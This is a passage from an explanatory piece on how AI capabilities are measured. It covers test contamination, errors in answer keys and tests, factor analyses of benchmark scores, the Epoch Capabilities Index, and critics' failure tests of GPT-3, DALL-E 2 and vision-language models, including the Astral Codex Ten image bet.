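Their most surprising finding is that secret test questions did not slow saturation. But the sample contained only four benchmarks with private questions, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. They also report that larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index for any given gap when n is larger. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, a difference that could be due to chance.

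### GPT-3's contamination audit

A model can score well on a test because its training data contained the questions. This was a particular concern for Brown and colleagues because they trained GPT-3 on a large part of the public web, and they published one of the first detailed audits of this overlap.

Before training, the team used a program to search the data for any sequence of 13 words that also appeared in a test. The program was meant to delete each match and the 200 characters on either side. It ignored sequences that appeared in more than ten training documents, since these were mostly stock phrases and legal boilerplate. A bug left many overlaps in place, particularly in long documents such as books. The team noticed the bug only after training, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

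GPT-3's developers therefore estimated after training how much this overlap had affected its scores. For each benchmark, they flagged every question that shared a run of words with the training data (8 to 13 words for most tests) and called the remaining questions clean. If GPT-3 had relied on memorised answers, it should have done worse on the clean questions than on the full test. They flagged more than half of the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores barely changed on the clean questions alone.

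The comparison makes the effect look smaller than it is, because the full test includes the clean questions. If a share f of the questions is flagged, then

score on flagged − score on clean = (score on full − score on clean) / f

The team flagged 29% of the questions in PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. GPT-3 scored 3 points lower on the clean questions than on the full set, so it did about 10 points better on flagged questions than on clean ones. On the Winograd pronoun test, the team flagged 45% of the questions and the clean score was 2.6 points lower than the full score, so the difference was about 6 points.

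Neither difference proves that GPT-3 had memorised answers, since the flagged questions may have been easier. Brown and colleagues checked this for PIQA by looking at smaller models, which can memorise less, and found a similar drop, so easier questions are the likelier explanation. For Winograd, they found 132 of the test's problems in the training data, though in a different format.

Flagged questions were also not necessarily contaminated. Reading tests such as SQuAD2 had more than 90% of their questions flagged, but the matches were mostly source passages from Wikipedia, without the questions or answers. LAMBADA had substantial real contamination, but the model's score on the clean questions was within half a point of its score on the full test. Wikipedia-based tests of next-word prediction had so few clean questions left that the team didn't report results.

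The audit is fairly good evidence that copied questions did not produce most of GPT-3's scores. But it could not detect paraphrases or translations, because a question reworded every few words shares no long run of words with the original.

Atari has a problem similar to contamination. The emulated console is deterministic, so the same button presses always produce the same game, and an agent can memorize a winning sequence without reacting to the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed stricter rules, including a chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. Toromanoff and colleagues set that chance at 25%. Under these rules, which also hid the number of lives left and allowed every joystick action, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.2% of the world record to 2.6%.

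### Wrong answers in the answer key

A benchmark can also mark right answers wrong. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked 5,700 MMLU questions by hand and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. Some questions had the wrong option marked as correct. Others had two right answers, had no right answer, or were too unclear to answer. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked contained errors.

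If all of those errors made the marked answer wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. The true ceiling is probably somewhat higher, since a model can still pick the marked option on an unclear question. The errors made little difference to GPT-3's result, because it got more than half of the test wrong. But among models that score around 90%, a difference of one or two points may depend more on how they handle flawed questions than on their knowledge of the subjects.

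The errors are also spread unevenly across subjects. The average error rate of 6.5% is tolerable in an overall score, but virology has so many faulty questions that its score is close to useless until someone corrects them.

### Harder replacements

When models approach the top of a benchmark, researchers usually build a harder one. BIG-Bench Hard (2022) consists of 23 BIG-bench tasks on which no earlier model had beaten the average human rater. In the paper that introduced it, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the tasks when prompted to write out its reasoning, and Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, did so on 17. The prompts did not change the models' weights, so the earlier scores had understated what the models could do.

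BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) replaces each of those tasks with a harder one that tests a similar skill. It uses a harmonic mean, which punishes uneven performance. A model that scores 90% on one task and 10% on another has an ordinary average of 50%, but a harmonic mean of

2 / (1/90 + 1/10) = 18

When BIG-Bench Extra Hard was released, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8% on it and the best reasoning model 44.8%. Its designers considered the earlier BIG-Bench Hard saturated, while Akhtar and colleagues list BIG-Bench Hard among the benchmarks that still separate the top models. Both could be right, since the best scores can be near the maximum and still far enough apart to distinguish the models.

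MMLU-Pro (2024) has about 12,000 questions, with ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, which lowers the score for guessing from 25% to 10%. It also drops many easy questions and adds more that need reasoning. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower on it than on MMLU. Some of that drop comes from guesses being right less often. A model that knows the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses at the rest would score 70% with four options and 64% with ten.

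Humanity's Last Exam (2025) collects 2,500 questions from specialists in many fields. Its organisers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. The first scores, below 10%, were therefore low by design and are a poor guide to how models would do on a typical expert question. By November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools. Questions at this level are also hard to check. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research.

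### Tests that fail correct programs

SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. In each one, a model tries to repair a piece of software, and automated tests then check the repaired code. "Verified" means that OpenAI had people screen the problems in 2024, but in February 2026 OpenAI published a critical audit of the benchmark.

The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and found flawed tests in at least 59.4% of them. Akhtar and colleagues write that some tests are too narrow or too wide and reject code that works. A test might, for example, require a function name that the problem never mentioned. About 82 problems are flawed, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that fixed everything correctly could score as low as 84%. If scores levelled off slightly below that, the cause would be the flawed tests, even though it would look like a limit of the models.

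OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. The two faults don't cancel out, because a model that has memorized the original repair may use the unstated function name and pass a test that an equally good programmer would fail. The benchmark can therefore rank a model that memorized more above one that programs better. The 59.4% shouldn't be applied to the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose problems that models tended to fail.

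### What a high average implies about a single task

If a model averages 90% over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with subjects weighted equally and correct answer keys, it can score below 50% on at most 11 of them. A twelfth would bring the average below 90% even if every other score were perfect. The model therefore has at least a four in five chance of getting half or more of the questions right in a subject picked at random.

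A virologist, however, is interested in one particular subject. A model with the same average could score zero in as many as five subjects, including virology, so only its virology score shows how well it does there. The mean of uncapped Atari scores is even less informative about individual games, because a high score in one game, such as Beam Rider, can make up for dozens of failures.

An average score supports conclusions about tasks outside the suite only if the suite is a fair sample of them. Bellemare and colleagues came close to this by drawing their 50 test games at random from a list of 123, so a design that did well on the 50 would probably do well on most of the other 73. MMLU's subjects and Gato's control tasks were not drawn at random from a larger list.

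A high score on a task may not carry over to a slightly different version of it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games in ways meant to make them no harder. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This should make no difference to a player who watches the ball, but agents trained on the normal game had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, and their performance dropped. All the agents tested did worse on average across the altered games, although one, IMPALA, stayed above human level. The 128 people tested, who each had only 10 to 15 minutes of practice on a normal game, adapted far better than the agents.

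## Statistical studies across many models

Researchers can compare many models on the same tests to see whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on the rest. If they do, a single general ability might lie behind all the scores. These studies are observational. Researchers don't train models for them, but take existing scores, often from a public leaderboard, and look for a few underlying factors that could explain the scores. This makes it easy to include hundreds of models, but the researchers can't control how the models differ.

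### How one number can stand for many scores

This table gives invented scores for five models on two tests:

| Model | Reading | Maths | Average | Reading minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 25 | 30 | +5 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 40 | −5 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 55 | 65 | 60 | −5 |
| E | 75 | 65 | 70 | +5 |

The last two columns contain the same information as the two test scores, since adding them gives the reading score and subtracting them gives the maths score. But the models differ far more in their averages than in the last column. The squared distances from the mean add up to 1,000 for the averages and 100 for the last column, so the average accounts for 1,000/1,100, or 91%, of the variance.

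Principal component analysis does the same for any number of tests. A program finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. Factor analysis, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work of 1904 on human abilities, also separates what the tests share from what is specific to each one. In its simplest form, with scores measured from their average,

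score = loading × g + error

where g is the model's general ability and the loading is how strongly the test depends on it. *AI Cartography* (2026) contrasts this single-factor model with the opposite extreme, in which every benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability. Treating language models like people sitting a test is an analogy that *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes as "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

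If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component's share of the variance is

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

If every pair of ten tests correlates at 0.5, the first component explains 55% of the variance, so a factor that explains "most of the variance" may reflect only moderate correlations. Random data also has a largest component, so researchers generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that are larger than the random ones.

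### Three factors or one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found three factors that together explained 82% of the variance in scores, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting text). The factor model fitted the data poorly, as they had expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples gave much the same factors.

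The separate reasoning factor depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's largest InstructGPT model, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it. No other model scored above 1.04. Based on the squares of the published scores, these two account for 78% of the factor's variance. The factor may therefore largely reflect what OpenAI did to one model after pretraining.

The language-modelling factor is informative because its tasks measure loss directly, in different units. Its correlation with reasoning was only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero with 29 models. BLOOM and GPT-NeoX predicted text best but were mediocre at reasoning. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse. Loss may track ability well among models with the same pretraining data, but it tracked it poorly across this more varied group.

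Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample of 591 models, which they kept after removing near-copies from 3,862 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. The correlations among their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human ability tests. One general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. They had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, for knowledge and reading.

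These results conflict less than they seem to, because one large component and several correlated factors can both fit the same table of scores. The average correlation in the data of Burnell and colleagues was 0.56, so by the formula above, a first component would have explained at least 58% of the variance. Their method instead divided the shared variance among three correlated factors.

Most of the newer analyses find one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used widely reported benchmarks, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a small set of knowledge, maths and coding tests, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) used only tests of creativity.

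| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor (%) | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33 | Two, with 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66 | One |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75 | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90 | None |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5 | None |

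The percentages are not directly comparable, because the studies used different methods and a small set of tests tends to give a larger share. The 90% comes from the fewest models and the fewest tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports almost no correlation (0.04) between the coding test HumanEval and the harder version of MMLU. But it required a minimum of only five models for each pair of tests, and with so few the true correlation could be almost anything.

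*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one component explained almost 70% of the variance in benchmark scores, and that two smaller ones each explained more than expected by chance. It used three dimensions to predict scores.

### A profile for one developer

A second dimension also appeared when the research organisation Epoch AI analysed its own collection of benchmark results. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component explained about half the variance and gave every benchmark a positive weight. The second, which was only borderline significant, favoured models that were good at operating computers and completing office tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

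Many models lacked scores on some tests, so Epoch estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This could exaggerate the pattern, since a missing Claude score would often be estimated from other Claude models. Still, the profile matches Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents. It suggests that a developer can improve some abilities much more than others, which would be difficult if all scores depended on one underlying ability.

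### Scaling laws from published scores

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted scaling laws to about 100 public models instead of training new ones. A single curve of score against compute doesn't fit every model family, because some developers get more from the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore used a small set of general capabilities to relate compute to scores. In their model, capabilities grow with compute at a rate specific to each family, and they determine task scores in the same way for every family.

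Suppose one model family needs 10²² operations to reach a level of capability that another reaches with 10²¹. Their scores on a coding test form two curves when plotted against compute but one when plotted against capability, so models from both families can help predict the next model's score.

With this approach, Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves and could be predicted from small models. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its results on simpler benchmarks. The GPT-4 prediction is good evidence that scores on different tasks are linked, but weaker evidence that anyone could have forecast GPT-4's performance before its training, because it relied on tests of the finished model.

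### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing models released years apart is difficult because the old tests are too easy for new models and the new tests too hard for old ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible scores were missing. Their formula is

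score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the score is 50%. A program adjusts all three sets of numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Adding the same amount to every C and D would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs a fixed point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of choosing between two ways to complete a sentence, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is

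1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)) ≈ 0.83

or 83%. GPT-5, at 2.65, should score 93%. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, the same two models would score 12% and 90%. One benchmark can therefore make progress look slow while another makes it look sudden.

The formula doesn't account for guessing, which alone would score 50% on WinoGrande. It also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

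Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's index value corresponds to a different score on each benchmark. For example, Epoch gives GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, an index value of about 142. The model scores 78% on a practice mathematics competition and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath.

Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, lists GPT-4 at 122 and the highest-scoring model by late 2026 at 174. An earlier Epoch table listed GPT-4 at 125.8. The values change as Epoch adds results and revises its method, most recently in November 2026, when it adopted a Bayesian model to better estimate uncertainty. The values below come from several editions, so small differences between them mean little.

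| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 122 to 126 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| Highest-scoring model | By late 2026 | 174 |

### Faster growth since 2024

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. A separate Epoch analysis found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. The faster growth may therefore come mainly from one new method rather than from a general speedup.

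The evidence for an acceleration was weaker in the original study. Ho and colleagues estimated that growth had become 1.95 times as fast, but when they ran their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it compared. One of the three was the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete about half the time.

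The apparent size of the acceleration also depends on the index's scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Stretching the lower part of the index would keep the models in the same order but could make the acceleration disappear. The claim that models released since 2024 have moved up this index faster is therefore safer than the claim that their general ability has grown twice as fast.

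### Why scores might rise together

Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age. Model scores on different tasks can rise together for a similar reason, since newer models usually have more compute and better training data for all of them. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide span of years correlate more strongly because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

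Ilić and Gignac's sample partly avoids this problem. Before their last round of removing near-copies, the middle half of their models had submission dates within 99 days of one another. They also measured model size, which explained only about 25% of the variation in general ability. The standard formula for removing the effect of size from a correlation between two tests is

adjusted r = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²) × (1 − r₂ₛ²)]

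where r₁₂ is the correlation between the tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with size. General ability correlated with size at 0.54. If each test did too, the average correlation of 0.73 would fall only to about 0.62. Size alone therefore cannot explain the common factor, but the amount and quality of training data still could. Ilić and Gignac lacked this information for enough of their models.

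Ho and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of compute by comparing models within each of three LLaMA families, since models in the same family were trained with the same recipe. On average, ten times as much compute raised a model's capability score by about 0.39, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also estimated, with great uncertainty, that better methods raised the score by about 0.3 a year at fixed compute. Both more compute and newer methods can therefore raise a model's score on the common factor.

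Another possibility is that developers work on the same benchmarks. Epoch describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" one, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" one, developers must work on each ability separately, but they improve them all because customers want them all. A new test of something unusual could help tell these worlds apart, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

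*AGC-Bench* tested whether its creativity factor merely reflected general capability, and reports that it did not. The factor also appeared in repeated random samples of 60 of the 83 models. A few unusual models are therefore unlikely to have produced it, but random sampling cannot remove an influence that affected nearly all of the models, such as a shared emphasis on certain skills.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest index values. The index might still rank the six models correctly.

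The tests may also resemble one another. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, and their three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Each set had about 50 questions or fewer, and the average model did only slightly better than guessing, so much of the variation in scores was probably noise. Correlations can therefore reflect the length and difficulty of tests as well as the abilities they require.

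Ho and colleagues note a related problem with their own method. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without testing the models on anything new. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, results on the number of factors conflict partly because the tests do not cover a wide enough range of abilities. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover such a range for people, and AI systems may need a different range.

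### A common factor without a common mechanism

If ten laboratories each trained 57 separate networks, one per Atari game, as DeepMind did with Agent57, the laboratories with more money and better engineers would probably do better in most games. A factor analysis of the ten sets of scores would find a strong general factor, even though each network could play only one game. The factor would reflect differences between laboratories and would not be evidence of how one network handles several tasks.

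Correlations can also arise because tasks require overlapping skills. A maths problem written in words requires both reading and arithmetic, so scores on such problems will correlate with scores on tests of each skill, even if a model uses separate parts of its network for reading and arithmetic.

A weak common factor would not rule out a shared mechanism either. Factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If every model in a sample had the same general procedure for following a story and used it equally well, that procedure would add nothing to the variance in scores, however many tasks depended on it.

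To find out whether two skills are connected inside a model, researchers have to change one and measure the other. Sarch and colleagues trained models only on spatial questions, and the models' science and mathematics scores rose too.

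## Tests designed to find failures

A benchmark estimates how often a model succeeds across many tasks. Some researchers instead guess which ability a model lacks and write a few simple problems that would expose the gap. A high average on exam questions, for example, does not show whether a model can draw one cube on top of another. Between 2020 and 2022, critics of deep learning collected failures of this kind in GPT-3, in Flamingo and in DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that draws pictures from written descriptions. Newer models now succeed on many of the published examples. Researchers still disagree about whether these models have gained the missing ability or have only become familiar with the examples.

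### How much one failure proves

A failure shows that a model is unreliable on the prompt tested. It is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a different wording might have worked.

Suppose that 60% of sensible wordings bring out an ability if the model has it, and that a tester begins by thinking it equally likely that the model has it or lacks it. After one failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

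(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 29%

After five failures with independent wordings, it is about 1%. But five nearly identical wordings provide little more evidence than one.

Gwern Branwen, in *GPT-3*, an essay he began in 2020, argues that testing can prove that a model has certain knowledge but not that it lacks it. He writes that what matters is whether any prompt works. His examples come from GPT-3's weakest results. On the word-meaning test WiC, where Brown and colleagues never beat chance, he reports that better prompts raised the score above 70%. Putting commas in long numbers also greatly improved GPT-3's arithmetic, because it changes how software splits the digits into tokens. Even GPT-3's developers, who knew the model better than anyone, had understated its abilities by using prompts that failed.

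His rule needs a limit, though, because a success can be luck. If a question has two possible answers, a tester who keeps rewording it will soon get the right one from a model that is guessing. A prompt's success is convincing evidence when it works on many questions, as the WiC prompts reportedly did.

### GPT-3 and the cranberry juice

In August 2020, the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, an article about GPT-3's grasp of everyday life. They gave the model the beginnings of short stories and judged its continuations. In one story, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer's suit trousers are stained, and in GPT-3's continuation the lawyer decides to wear a bathing suit to court.

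Marcus and Davis expected the objection about wording and tested it themselves. When they presented the juice story as a question with two options, dangerous or safe, GPT-3 correctly chose safe. They replied that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument about whether to trust GPT-3, but it leaves open what the model had learned. (A single right answer out of two options leaves it open as well.)

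The full list of results is more informative than the article. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) report 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers across 157 tests. They call these totals "essentially meaningless". They wrote the test stories to be difficult, tried them first on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game continued sensibly, without counting them.

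They ran most stories at two settings. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable next token, while at 0.7 it picks partly at random. The results often differed:

| Story | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | Failure | Failure |
| Getting a wide table through a doorway | Failure | Success |
| Stirring lemonade with a cigarette | Success | Failure |
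| Where a child was born, with the mother in Barcelona and the father in Tokyo | Success | Failure |

The magazine article printed the table and lemonade stories as failures without mentioning that GPT-3 had succeeded on each at the other setting. Of these four stories, only the juice story is good evidence of a gap in GPT-3's knowledge.

Critics also objected to the grading. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and a story about someone trying to drink soup with their eyeglasses is likely to continue strangely. Marcus and Davis marked GPT-3's continuation as a failure because it had the diner borrow a neighbour's spoon.

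Two years later the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the failed stories to a newer version of GPT-3, which got four right and gave one questionable answer. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, pointed out that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never decline. The bias is large. If the old model had a 45% chance of getting each story right on any attempt, retesting six failures would produce about three successes on average even with no improvement, and four or more about a quarter of the time.

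Davis and Marcus therefore reran the whole set, which had 80 stories after they removed duplicates. The share of successes rose from 45% to 50%, which is within the range of chance for samples this small. The new version rambled less, but it failed some questions that the earlier one had answered correctly. For example, GPT-3 correctly answered in 2020 that six frogs on a log, minus two, plus three, makes seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

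None of these totals comes with a human score for comparison. Alexander provided a rough one on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, by asking a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, against GPT-3's 63%. This is an anecdote, since Alexander tested one child and graded the answers himself, but it fairly illustrates that young children fail such questions too, and nobody concludes from those failures that a five-year-old lacks a faculty that adults have.

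### DALL-E 2 and the red cube

DALL-E 2's best-known failure was on the prompt "a red cube on top of a blue cube", which OpenAI reported in its own paper on the model. The pictures contained cubes and both colours, but often in the wrong arrangement. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to work out the meaning of a whole from its parts and how they are combined.

Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, gave DALL-E 2 fourteen descriptions written to be difficult and looked at ten pictures for each. Five descriptions produced at least one entirely correct picture, but none produced ten. If a description named two or three objects, DALL-E 2 nearly always drew all of them, but it sometimes gave a feature to the wrong object. Asked for a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumps over it, the model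 drew the animals and the rope but never got more than one of the relations right. Given "an old man is talking to his parents", it never drew parents who looked older than the man.

Marcus and colleagues note that the right standard depends on the use, since an artist needs one good picture while a safety-critical system has to be right every time. The same model can meet the first standard and fail the second. If each picture has a 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of ten is right is 89%, but the chance that all ten are right is about one in ten million. Even at 90% per picture, all ten would be right only 35% of the time.

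CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions, was probably part of the cause. DALL-E 2 was partly built on it. To tell a picture of a red cube and a blue cube from pictures of dogs and beaches, a network only needs to detect "red", "blue" and "cube", so it rarely has to identify which cube is which. Surge AI, a data-labeling company, likened DALL-E to a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order.

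Newer models were not better at everything. Marcus points out in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence* (2022) that one of DALL-E 2's predecessors did better on the red cube prompt.

The same essay discusses Flamingo. Murray Shanahan, a DeepMind researcher, had published a conversation in which the model misunderstood a picture, and Jean-Baptiste Alayrac, its lead author, had added more examples. Nobody counted the conversations that went well, so the examples show that such mistakes happened but not how often. The Flamingo paper had already acknowledged that they happened. Marcus's argument depends on the kind of mistake. He writes that he would take his children to a neurologist if they routinely made such errors. Errors that no healthy person makes are good evidence that a model works differently from a person, but weaker evidence about how good such a model can become.

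### Winoground: the same words in a different order

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) turned this suspicion into a scored test. Four experts wrote 400 pairs of captions and found a picture for each caption. The captions in a pair use exactly the same words in a different order, such as "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree", so a model that ignores word order cannot tell them apart.

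The model scores how well each caption fits each picture, which gives four numbers. In this invented example, each picture belongs with the caption of the same number:

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Picture 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The model passes on captions because it scores each picture higher with its own caption than with the other one. It fails on pictures because it scores caption 2 higher with picture 1 than with picture 2. The group score requires both, so the model gets no credit for this pair. To pass, a model must give the two correct matches the two highest of the four scores. If it guesses, all six choices for the top two are equally likely, so it passes one time in six, or 16.7%.

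Thrush and colleagues tested twelve kinds of model, and none did much better than chance. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports that CLIP scores 31.25% on captions, 11% on pictures and 8.75% as a group score. Guessing would score 25% on captions and 25% on pictures. The low picture score suggests a bias as well as an inability to match pictures to captions, because a model that rates one picture higher whatever the caption, as in the table, always fails on pictures.

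To measure human performance, Thrush and colleagues showed each combination of caption and picture to at least ten online workers and asked whether the two matched. The workers' group score was 85.5%.

Some of the gap is unrelated to word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of the examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual or barely grammatical captions. But these examples can't explain scores near chance on the whole test.

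Larger models score much closer to humans. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, report a group score of 69.75% for GPT-4.1, still well below the human score. They also argue that the group score is too strict. Since each picture has exactly one caption, they compare the totals for the two possible pairings. In the example, the correct pairing has 0.80 + 0.55 = 1.35 and the wrong one has 0.75 + 0.50 = 1.25, so the model passes. On this measure, GPT-4.1 scores 91.38%, and SigLIP, a small model related to CLIP, rises from 10.25% to 67%.

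Zhu, Zhang and Tang call GPT-4.1's result the first to surpass human performance on Winoground. The comparison is unfair to people because guessing scores 50% on the new measure, and the workers saw one caption and one picture at a time, without knowing that the examples came in matched pairs. They would very likely score above 85.5% under the new rule. The new measure is more convincing for SigLIP, which had evidently learned something about word order that the group score did not reflect.

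### Alexander's bet on five pictures

Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix DALL-E 2's errors within months. A reader called Vitor thought that this would need a real model of the world, and in June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would draw ten pictures for each of five descriptions:

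- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

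Alexander would win if at least one picture in ten was right in every detail for three of the five. Branwen would settle disagreements.

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Google's Imagen would not generate images of people, so he replaced them with robots, and he judged that it succeeded on three of the five prompts. Many readers disagreed. Surge AI's professional raters accepted only the cat. They found no clear bell on the llama's tail, and they thought the robot hardly looked like a farmer and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

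| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 or 3 | A LessWrong user or Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Branwen |

DALL-E 3 was already reliable on one description, the one with a cat. Edwin Chen of Surge AI reports in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* that it got nine of ten pictures right. Alexander and the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* disagreed about Imagen 3. The post marked only the raven picture as a failure, while Alexander also saw no lipstick on the fox.

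GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, drew all five scenes correctly at the first attempt, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025). Branwen had argued for the scaling hypothesis, so he was not the most neutral judge, but he agreed that Alexander had won. Vitor also conceded, which matters more. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* records his concession and his complaint that Alexander had changed the terms and announced results without consulting him, for which Alexander apologised.

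The bet supports the claim that such errors would go away without a new theory of intelligence. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the design changed as well. DALL-E 2 was a separate program that gradually turned random noise into a picture. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o generates images within a model that also handles text, and it produces each picture as a sequence. A model that has learned language from a huge amount of text may be better at working out who is holding what. That would be positive transfer from text to drawing, but OpenAI published no comparison with a similar model trained only to draw.

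### Marcus's reply, and a test of it

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that GPT-4o has mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have trained the model on similar pictures. The model may succeed on these known examples because of a patch that doesn't help with new ones.

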